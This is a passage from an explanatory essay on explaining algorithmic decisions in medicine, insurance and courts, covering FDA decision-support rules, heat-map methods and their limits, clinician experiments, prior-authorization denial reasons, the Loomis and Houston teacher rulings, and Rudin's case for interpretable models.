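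He suggests that language models could write the justifications from the facts of the case and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented claims. The rules might keep the model from misstating the law, but they would not correct a tool that had identified the wrong factors. Ruth would then receive a well-argued letter giving reasons that had little to do with her refusal.

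## Explanations for doctors and patients

In medicine, the explanation often goes to a doctor, who can overrule the software but usually had no part in building it. American law gives software companies a strong reason to explain their products to doctors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software that helps diagnose or treat patients as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some of this software is exempt if a health professional can check the basis for its recommendations.

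### The FDA's independent-review criterion

Software has to meet four conditions to escape. It must:

- not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as the trace of a heartbeat;
- work from medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline;
- support or give recommendations to a health professional, so tools for patients don't qualify;
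- be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation instead of relying primarily on it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026) sets out what a company should provide to meet the fourth condition. The company should state the software's purpose and its intended users and patients. It should list the information the software needs and explain in plain language how its developers built and tested it, including whose data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data. These are recommendations, and a company can take another approach if it still lets the professional do the review.

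This is much more than an American lender has to put in a credit denial notice. Most of the information concerns the model in general, because a doctor needs to know whether the developers tested the software on patients like hers. The FDA wants companies to provide it even if the software is complex or proprietary. The agency also warns them against overloading doctors, and suggests putting the most useful information first and making the rest available on request.

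One of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, fails even though its maker discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The maker doesn't adequately disclose what the software takes from the patient's record, or how the training cases varied in breast density, ethnicity and other respects. Doctors also can't see the key variables behind a recommendation. Another example, a tool that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies, fails because doctors can't get the full study reports or see which studies best match their patient.

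The FDA doesn't explain how a company should work out the key variables. A company with a complex model therefore faces the same choices of method and reference point as lenders do.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition however good its explanation is, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review it. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore counts as a device. The FDA is worried about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when people have to act quickly. An earlier version of the guidance, from January 6, also described urgency as a failure of the third condition in one place. Lawyers in the National Law Review thought this might be an oversight, and the FDA removed the reference three weeks later.

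The fourth condition depends on what the software is meant to let doctors do, which is easier to establish than what they actually do. The FDA says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". A company could supply everything on the list and still sell a tool whose recommendations most doctors accept without looking at the basis for them.

### A risk score and an X-ray

The FDA's examples include software that predicts heart disease and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and level of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. Under its 2022 guidance, a risk score for a specific disease failed the third condition. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software like this if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

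Suppose such a tool adds up points, and gives a patient, Joan, 3 for smoking, 2 for blood pressure, 1 for weight and 4 for BNP. In the study behind the tool, 18% of people with 10 points had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, compared with 9% of people with 6 points. These figures are invented. Joan's doctor knows that Joan has kidney disease, which can raise BNP by itself. The doctor can see that 4 of the 10 points came from BNP, and can read in the study's description that it excluded people with kidney disease. The doctor therefore has good reason to think that 18% is too high for Joan, but can't read the right figure from her score.

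The doctor needed the points to see where Joan's score came from, and she needed the description of the study to learn that nobody had tested the tool on patients like Joan.

A tool that does a simple calculation can still be regulated. According to the FDA, the same kind of heart tool would be a device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours or used genetic variants whose relevance to the recommendation isn't established.

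A neural network that looks for pneumonia on a chest X-ray fails the first condition because it analyzes a medical image. No explanation can make up for that, so its maker has to follow the rules for devices, which can require FDA clearance or approval before sale. But if a radiologist puts the same finding in words, writing that the X-ray shows a cloudy patch in the left lung, a tool that matches this report to treatment guidelines can still avoid regulation.

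The distinction makes some sense, since a doctor can compare a written finding with a guideline but can't follow a network's calculation from thousands of pixels. But it is rough, because a complex model that reads only text and test results could qualify even if its calculation is just as hard to follow.

### How heat maps are made

Companies and researchers often explain image software with a heat map, a colored layer over the image that marks the areas that mattered most to the result. One widely used method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017. It relies on the way many image networks work. They contain filters, each of which responds to some visual pattern, and the last layer of filters produces a coarse grid for each pattern showing how strongly it appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

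1. It calculates how much the score for a diagnosis, such as pneumonia, would change if the values in each grid rose slightly.
2. It averages these effects over each grid to get a weight for that pattern.
3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and replaces negative totals with zero.
4. It stretches the result over the X-ray and colors the highest values red.

In symbols, the heat in cell (i, j) is

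max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

where Aᵏᵢⱼ is the strength of pattern k in that cell and αₖ is the pattern's weight. Other methods work on individual pixels. They calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the score, and a version called SmoothGrad averages the results over many copies of the image with random noise added.

Grad-CAM adds the weighted responses of a network's filters into one heat map, so the map can't show which filter produced the heat. Suppose a network is trained to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a plastic tube called a chest drain. One filter responds to the edge of a collapsed lung and has a weight of 3, and another responds to the tube and has a weight of 2. If one patient's X-ray has an edge of strength 2 and no tube in some cell of the map, the heat there is 3 × 2 = 6. If another patient's X-ray has a tube of strength 3 and no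 edge in that cell, the heat is 2 × 3 = 6. Both patients' doctors see the same red patch in a plausible place, but the network's score for the second patient depends on a treatment that patient has already had.

Listing the patterns separately wouldn't solve the problem, because a real network has hundreds of them and they are unlabeled. Many don't correspond to anything a doctor would recognize.

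Networks do learn to use chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported on a network that detected collapsed lungs. It scored 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Patients without a drain most need the diagnosis. The researchers found the difference by labeling the drains and measuring the two groups separately. A heat map might not have revealed the network's reliance on drains, since a drain lies in the same part of the chest as the collapsed lung.

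Some maps don't even show reliably where the network found its evidence. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned values in image networks with random ones, which should have changed the maps completely. Grad-CAM passed this test, but some other methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so they were mostly tracing outlines in the picture. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods on chest X-rays and found that none located abnormalities as well as radiologists did. This result is harder to interpret, because a map that misses the abnormality may be wrong about the network, or it may correctly show that the network relied on another part of the image.

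A counterfactual image can give more detail. A program alters the X-ray until the network's answer changes, so the doctor can compare the two versions and see what is different. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a randomized comparison of this method with two others, including LIME. The 118 participants, who were not medical experts, understood the counterfactual images better, trusted them more and were more satisfied with them. The program that alters the image is also a complex model, and it can add details unrelated to the original result.

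### The argument for putting validation first

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that doctors shouldn't rely on explanations such as heat maps to judge individual results. A heat map for pneumonia may highlight part of a lung, but the doctor can't tell whether the network responded to a cloudy patch, the border of the heart or a texture left by the X-ray machine. She is likely to assume it used the feature she would have used. The map can therefore make her more confident without giving her much evidence that the result is right.

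Ghassemi and colleagues wanted hospitals and regulators to focus on validation, which means measuring how well a model performs on patients it was not built from, including patients at other hospitals and in different groups. They compared this with how medicine treats drugs. Doctors have prescribed acetaminophen for decades without fully understanding how it works, because there is good evidence of what it does. They still saw a use for explanations in finding faults in a model or auditing it, but they objected to using them to reassure a doctor about one patient.

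Validation showed that a widely used model for predicting sepsis performed worse than its developer had reported. The developer, the medical records company Epic, had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on the scale described above. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, it scored 0.63 and missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. A doctor could have read a faithful explanation of every alert without discovering the missed cases, because the model gave no alerts for those patients.

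Defenders of explanation can reply that validation measures performance over a group, while a doctor decides about one person. Joan's risk score could be well validated and still mislead her doctor because of her kidney disease. That is a good reason to show the doctor which facts raised the score, but a weaker reason to show heat maps, which don't identify facts in this way.

The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because a model's accuracy can change when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients, while a pill's chemistry is the same in every hospital. Validation would have to continue after a hospital starts using the model, and an explanation might give an early warning that something had changed. Zech and colleagues (2018), for example, found that a network for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from. Their heat maps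 highlighted metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. Ghassemi and colleagues accept this kind of use, and it worked here because the markers were far from the lungs.

Amann and colleagues (2022) took a middle position in *To explain or not to explain?* They studied software that analyzes emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and concluded that the value of an explanation depends on the setting, the users, the software's role in the decision and how well its developers have validated it. An emergency dispatcher has seconds to act, so a detailed explanation may be useless to her, though it could help whoever reviews the call later.

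The FDA's criterion doesn't fit neatly on either side, because the agency asks companies for both the results of their validation studies and the basis of each recommendation. This combination seems right for tools like Joan's, where the doctor can use both. With image software, we have to rely mostly on evidence that it works until there is better evidence that doctors can use the explanations.

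### Experiments on doctors

Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known experiment on this question in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. They asked 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, look at their chest X-rays, and judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each participant judged two cases without help, then six with a model's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model in three of the six cases and from deliberately biased models in the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

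Without help, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted areas that had little to do with the disease, which should have warned the participants. But the estimated benefit of the heat maps with these models was only 2.3 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The study therefore doesn't rule out that heat maps help somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave much of the harm in place.

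The participants worked from written cases, so they couldn't examine anyone or order another test. The models were more badly biased than a hospital would knowingly accept. The experiment took place in 2022 and early 2023, when few clinicians had much experience with such tools. Doctors who use one every day might learn to spot its mistakes, or they might stop checking for them.

A study by Prinster and colleagues (2024) suggests that a more convincing explanation can make the problem worse. They gave 220 physicians AI advice on chest X-rays, with either the relevant area marked on the image or a more general explanation of how the system reached its conclusions. When the advice was correct, physicians were more accurate with the marked images. But they also accepted advice with marked images more quickly, whether it was right or wrong.

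*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The neurosurgeons always saw the three versions in this order, so some of that increase might have come from having more time to think.

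Another of the eight studies surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM highly for being understandable and trustworthy. This is consistent with the result for the neurosurgeons, because doctors may like heat maps that do little to improve their accuracy. Similarly, the British borrowers were most satisfied with the letter that helped them least.

Some studies do find that explanations improve accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports such a result, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people agree with the AI will make them more accurate. The researchers recommend studying wrong advice next.

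In an invented example, an AI is right about strep throat in 80 cases out of 100. Doctors follow it in 85% of the cases where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong, so they get 68 + 10 = 78 cases right. If an explanation makes them follow the AI 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, they get 76 + 8 = 84 right. The explanation improves their accuracy without helping them tell good advice from bad, and they misdiagnose two patients they would otherwise have diagnosed correctly. A study that included only correct advice would show accuracy rising from 85% to 95% and would miss those two patients.

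Researchers can also give doctors a false explanation to check whether they use its content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test of this kind with ten cases. Clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with an explanation in which the researchers had shuffled the factors and their contributions. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations was plausible, and nobody told the clinicians that the explanations were false. If doctors are as accurate and confident with shuffled explanations as with real ones, then the content of the real ones is probably making no difference. Ten cases are too few to settle this for insulin, but the method would suit much larger trials, including trials of explanations written by language models.

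### When an insurer refuses treatment

A patient is more likely to need an explanation from her insurer than from her doctor's software. American insurers often require prior authorization, so the doctor must get their approval before giving a treatment. In a 2024 report by the American Medical Association, 29% of physicians said prior authorization had led to a severe adverse event for one of their patients. The association represents doctors, who generally dislike the process, but a wrongly refused treatment can do more harm than a wrongly refused credit card.

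Since the start of 2026, many insurers have had to give the doctor a specific reason when they refuse. The requirement comes from a rule by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health programs. CMS (2024) lists the insurers and programs it covers:

- Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on Medicare, the program for older and disabled Americans;
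- state Medicaid programs for people on low incomes, the related children's program CHIP, and the private plans that manage care for either;
- insurers that sell individual plans on the federally run health insurance exchanges.

The rule generally doesn't cover insurance that people get through an employer, or drugs. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2026), a proposal from April, would extend the duty to drugs from October 2027. In September 2026, CMS's guidance page for insurers, *Prior Authorization API*, still described the changes as proposed. Other rules already require Medicare Advantage plans to give reasons for refusing drugs.

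The eCFR's *Prior authorization requirements*, the version of the regulation for state Medicaid programs, requires "a specific reason for the denial" however the program sends it, but doesn't define the phrase. When people asked for a definition, CMS replied in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2024) that the terms were already clear. It added that an insurer could, for example, cite the part of the plan or the coverage criteria behind the denial, describe how the doctor's documents fell short, explain why the treatment is not necessary, or say that the patient has already had a similar one.

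CMS also provided a practical test. The doctor must be able to understand why the insurer refused and what to do next, whether that is to appeal, send more documents or choose another treatment. A standard code is not enough if it leaves this unclear. Suppose Joan's doctor asks for an MRI scan of her knee, and the insurer could send any of these replies:

| Reason for refusal | What the doctor could do |
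|---|---|
| "Not medically necessary" | Appeal without knowing what to argue |
| A code for incomplete documents | Send more records and hope they are the right ones |
| "Our software rated this scan as unlikely to change treatment" | Ask what the rating was based on |
| "We require six weeks of physical therapy first, and the records show three" | Send missing records, finish the therapy or argue for an exception |

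Only the last reply clearly passes. It resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the insurer doesn't have to choose a reference point, because it compares Joan with its own coverage criteria instead of with other patients. This works well for a criterion such as six weeks of therapy, but it is harder for a general one like medical necessity, where the insurer has to explain a judgment.

Górski's proposal that explanations should include legal reasons suits insurers better than banks, because an insurer has promised to cover certain treatments. If the insurer cites its coverage criteria, the doctor can dispute that reason by arguing that Joan meets them or that the insurer has misread its own policy.

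Such a reason may still leave out how the insurer came to refuse. One commenter on the rule wanted insurers to disclose whether they had used AI, whether a person was involved in the decision, and that person's name and credentials. CMS answered that how insurers make decisions was outside the rule's scope, but that decisions involving AI still had to comply with it. So an insurer could use software to mark Joan's request as one to refuse, have an employee find a criterion she didn't meet, and send her doctor a letter giving a specific and correct reason. The letter wouldn't show whether the software marked requests from some groups of patients more often than requests from others.

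Public statistics might reveal a little more, because the rule requires insurers to publish the percentages of requests they approve, refuse, and approve after an appeal. A plan that reverses most appealed refusals is probably refusing too many requests, although people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't. But insurers can combine all treatments except drugs in one set of figures, which could hide a faulty model used for a single type of scan. CMS has proposed that insurers also publish the number of requests, which would show how many people a small percentage represents.

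The new rule entitles doctors to a specific reason. Patients get their own notices under older rules, which remain in effect. Medicare Advantage plans must use a standard form to give patients the reason, the coverage rule and any information needed for approval. The form also includes an instruction for patients to share the decision with their doctor and discuss what to do next. State Medicaid programs must write their notices in plain language and make them accessible to people with disabilities or limited English. Plans on the federal exchanges must state the reason, any denial code and what it means, and the standard they applied.

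These notices account for the many patients who will need help. Joan may not know whether her physical therapy meets the insurer's definition, but her doctor's office probably does. Sending the reason to both seems better than trying to write one letter that suits them equally well.

### Limits on automated refusals

Some rules restrict who can refuse a treatment rather than what the refusal letter must contain. Before a Medicare Advantage plan refuses a treatment as medically unnecessary, a doctor or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the decision. Medicaid managed care plans must also leave refusals to someone with suitable expertise. In a February 2024 memo, CMS told Medicare Advantage plans that they could use algorithms to help with coverage decisions but had to base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. For example, a plan cannot end a patient's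 nursing care based only on a prediction of how long patients usually need it.

Several states have added their own limits. California's law, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI refuse treatment on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision, and any AI tool must consider the patient's own medical history instead of relying only on data about groups. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws with similar aims in 2025. State laws generally can't regulate Medicare Advantage plans or employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves, because federal law governs both.

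Requiring a human decision guarantees little if the human spends too little time on each case to review it independently. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help refuse more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account, and the claims were for care that patients had already received.

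Even a conscientious reviewer who sees the software's recommendation first is in much the same position as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, who became less accurate when the model was wrong. An insurer could measure the recommendation's influence by hiding it from reviewers in a random sample of cases and comparing how often they refuse requests with and without it. If they refused far less often without it, a second group of doctors could examine the cases where the decisions differed and judge which were right.

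## Risk scores in court: Loomis and the Houston teachers

Judges, like an insurer's reviewers, may see a computer's assessment of a person before deciding what to do with him. Several American states require judges to receive an estimate of how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In the best-known ruling on such scores, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a judge to consider a score that nobody in the courtroom could explain. A year later, a federal judge in Texas was much less tolerant of secret scores that a school district used to dismiss teachers.

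### The score in Loomis's sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His plea agreement still let the judge consider the shooting charges.

Before sentencing, the judge received a background report that included results from COMPAS, software the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any new crime, and violent crime. Loomis scored high on all three.

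The background report also cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor nevertheless urged the judge to use them. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk scores. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

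### What Loomis could check

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that using COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional guarantee that the government will follow fair procedures before taking away someone's life, liberty or property. He objected that he couldn't check whether the score was accurate, that it described groups instead of him, and that it took his sex into account.

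On accuracy, Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977). The judge in that case had imposed a death sentence partly because of information the lawyers had never seen, and the US Supreme Court found that this violated due process.

Loomis had seen more than that. His COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, and he could correct any wrong answers. But Northpointe treated the weights and the calculation as trade secrets. Loomis's expert, David Thompson, also testified that the judge couldn't tell whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

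The Wisconsin court thought *Gardner* was different because Loomis and the judge had the same report. Loomis could check the answers and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. This is a weak reply to his objection, since sharing a bar chart with the judge doesn't help much if neither of them knows how the software produced it. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe.

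The lawyers disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis's side thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it compared each defendant with others of the same sex. The court approved of using sex because men reoffend more often on average, and a tool that ignored this would be less accurate. The court also said Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

The court took more seriously the objection that COMPAS scores were based on group data. Wisconsin acknowledged in its own guidance that someone who had never committed a violent offense could get a medium or high violence score if he was young and unemployed, had an early first arrest and had failed on supervision. But the court expected judges to disregard scores that didn't fit the individual, and thought a score could still be useful alongside other information.

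### The limits and the warnings

The court therefore let judges consider COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A judge may use the score to help assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, as long as it isn't the deciding factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate in practice, because a judge who decides that supervision in the community would be unsafe will often send the person to prison.

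Every background report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge in writing that:

- the company has kept the weights and the calculation secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin;
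- Northpointe developed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

The court said these warnings should change as new research appears. Loomis's judge had not received all of them, but later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The court concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight" and upheld the sentence.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) made a similar distinction when it urged the US Supreme Court not to review the ruling, and the Court declined to review it. The distinction depends on judges knowing what influenced them. A judge who has the score and two other reasons for refusing probation may sincerely believe that the other two would have been enough, but nobody can rerun the hearing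 without the score to check.

### The Houston teachers' scores

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston Independent School District used software called EVAAS to rate many of its teachers. The software compared the test score growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. Teachers with a result of 2 or more were rated "well above" average, and those with a result below −2 were rated "well below".

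Suppose a teacher's students gained 3 points less than average. If the standard error is 1.5, her result is −3 divided by 1.5, or −2, which is rated "below" average. If the standard error is 1.4, her result is −2.14, which is rated "well below". To check her rating, she would need to know how the software calculated both the 3-point difference and the standard error.

The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and could decline to renew a teacher's contract because of low scores. But SAS, the company that made the software, wouldn't reveal its calculations even to the district. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued, and the district asked the court to reject their claims without a trial.

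In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (United States District Court, Southern District of Texas, 2017), Judge Stephen Smith let one of the Houston teachers' claims continue. Earlier rulings required public schools to give a teacher the reasons for dismissal in enough detail to "show any error that may exist". Houston's teachers received general descriptions of the method, a list of their students and the share of each student's teaching that the district attributed to them. The district admitted that the teachers couldn't recalculate their scores from this information. The teachers' expert had failed to do so even with much greater access to the code.

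Smith concluded that a teacher couldn't verify her score without the data behind every teacher's score. The district had said that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' scores.

Smith followed a 1982 case, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers could question the laboratory's director, but they couldn't have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed. The appeals court found that this violated due process. Smith thought the teachers had a stronger argument in one respect, because people generally accept drug tests, while experts still disagreed about whether scores like Houston's measured good teaching.

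The district objected that due process didn't entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but said that when a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy "is to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

The ruling left the case unresolved, and Smith rejected the teachers' claims that the scores were irrational, too vague and a violation of equal protection. Education Week (2017) reported that the two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

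### Why the rulings differ

| | Loomis | Houston teachers |
|---|---|---|
| At stake | Liberty | Employment |
| Role of the score | One of several reasons for refusing probation | An official ground for ending contracts |
| What the person could check | 21 answers about his record | A list of students and shares of teaching |
| Legal test | Accurate information that he had a chance to dispute | Reasons detailed enough to reveal an error |
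| What the person wanted | A new sentencing hearing | A ban on using the scores to end contracts |
| Result | Sentence upheld | Claim allowed to continue |

In a footnote, Smith described the score in *Loomis* as a "non-determinative factor". Houston had argued that its teachers' scores were non-determinative too, because a hearing officer could give them as much or as little weight as he liked. Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard the score the district used to identify ineffective teachers.

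The Wisconsin court accepted the sentencing judge's own account of the score's influence, while Smith looked for that influence in the district's targets and policies. Smith's method seems more reliable, because an institution's targets are on record and a person's account of his own reasoning is hard to check. It would be harder to use on a single judge, who has no target for how many people to imprison.

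The burden of proof mattered too. Loomis needed clear and convincing evidence that the sentencing judge had relied on an improper factor. In the Houston case, the district was trying to avoid a trial, so Judge Smith had to read the evidence in the teachers' favor.

It is still odd that a teacher who may lose her job can demand more detail about a score than a man who may go to prison. This is partly because American judges have long had wide discretion over sentences and the usual rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing, but those facts do little to justify the difference.

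### Testing the warnings by the Houston standard

Smith's ruling implies that an explanation is good enough if it lets the person verify and challenge the result. He defined accuracy narrowly, as using the right data and carrying out the company's own calculation correctly. He treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question, and thought the Constitution let governments use "blunt tools" there. A teacher could therefore verify her score completely and still lose her job because of a poor measure.

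This differs from the European standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which requires an explanation the affected person can understand. Thousands of lines of code and a large data set could meet Smith's standard, provided an expert could use them to reproduce the score. Most teachers would need their union to pay for the expert.

Loomis's report let him do only part of this checking. Suppose another defendant, Marcus, has a COMPAS report that lists 12 arrests, nine of which belong to his brother. He can show that the right number is three, but he can't tell whether the error changed his score. Correcting it might lower his score from 8 to 4 if the software counts every arrest, but would leave it at 8 if the software treats everyone with more than two arrests alike. The state could run the software again with the right number, but Marcus still couldn't find a mistake in the software itself.

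The Wisconsin warnings wouldn't help him with this, because they are the same for every defendant, so they fail the Houston standard. They are more useful on the question that Smith set aside, since Marcus's lawyer could use them to argue that the score deserves little weight because nobody has validated COMPAS for Wisconsin. But the judge can't learn from the warnings how much less weight to give it. In the experiment on hospital clinicians, heat maps that should have alerted them to a biased model did little to stop it from misleading them, and a standard paragraph in a report may not do better.

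Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. Marcus would then have some reasoning to appeal against, but he still couldn't check the calculation. Proving the score wrong would also gain him nothing if the judge said the sentence would have been the same anyway.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Courts could avoid much of this by using a model that anyone can check. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of complex ones with post-hoc explanations. She reasons that if such an explanation matched the complex model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can be sure who those people are.

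An explanation can also predict a model's results correctly for the wrong reasons. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American crime data, so a simple formula could reproduce a model's scores using race even if the model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it used such a formula to argue that COMPAS depended on race. ProPublica's finding that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants doesn't rely on the formula.

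Rudin adds that judges have to combine a score with facts the model leaves out. COMPAS, for example, doesn't count the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who doesn't know this may assume the score already includes it and give the crime too little weight.

As an alternative, she offers a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
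2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS, which Rudin helped to develop, found the rules by minimizing

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets how much an extra rule has to improve the predictions. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino and colleagues, 2017) set it at 0.005, so each additional rule had to prevent at least one error per 200 people. The program keeps searching until it proves that no other list made from the same conditions would do better.

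They tested CORELS on records of 6,907 people who had received COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. They split the records into ten parts and, for each part, built a list from the other nine and tested it on that one. The lists, which used slightly different age bands from Rudin's, correctly predicted whether someone would face a new charge within two years 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting any score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. Both results are modest, because 46% of these people did face a new charge, so predicting that nobody would is right 54% of the time.

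When Angelino and colleagues left out sex, CORELS produced a list of only two rules. It predicted a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offenses, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. This list was also about as accurate as COMPAS, which weakens the Wisconsin court's argument that a tool has to consider sex to be accurate. It doesn't refute the argument, since the list could be accurate on average but make worse predictions for women.

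A defendant could check either list in his head, and it would have fewer items than COMPAS, which uses more than 130. If staff mistype 1% of those items, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their files. Not every error would change a risk score, because COMPAS also assesses needs such as housing and treatment.

### What simplicity doesn't solve

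The Florida data may make it unusually easy to replace a complex model. Angelino and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy among CORELS and eight other methods on that data, which suggests that it had little more for a complex model to find. They also tried to predict whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped. Three of the other methods correctly predicted more of the weapons than CORELS did, but also raised more false alarms.

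Rudin limits her strongest claim to data with meaningful factors, such as age and prior offenses. She accepts that complex networks are much better at recognizing images, though she thinks developers can make parts of them interpretable. She also acknowledges that good simple models can take a lot of expertise and computing to build.

She suggests two possible rules for governments. One would ban a black-box model from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performed equally well. The other would only require organizations to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. The second, weaker rule seems a good place to start, because officials wouldn't first have to agree on what "equally well" means. The reported accuracy would also have been more useful to Loomis's judge than most of the warnings.

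A simple model can still be unfair. In the Florida data, the rule lists, like COMPAS, had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. Among people who faced no new charge, this is the share the model had predicted would face one. Angelino and colleagues point out that Black defendants in the data were, on average, younger and had more recorded crimes (4.4 compared with 2.6). They claim that people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can see the model, but not that their own lists are fair.

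The first of Rudin's rules predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including one who has never committed a crime. He can check this in a few seconds, but correcting his record won't help, because the record is right. He has to argue that courts shouldn't use such a rule at all. He may need a lawyer to make that argument, because in the British experiment on borrowers, people who saw the exact rule were worse at noticing an unreasonable refusal.

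Officials can also misapply a simple model. The Public Safety Assessment, which the Arnold Foundation developed for American courts, uses only nine factors and is completely public. Miscalculated scores in serious criminal cases still led to a lawsuit, according to Angelino and colleagues.

A company can also keep a simple model secret. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if Northpointe published it. But the company would probably then find it hard to charge courts for a model they could easily copy.

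### A Spanish ruling on a simple, secret program

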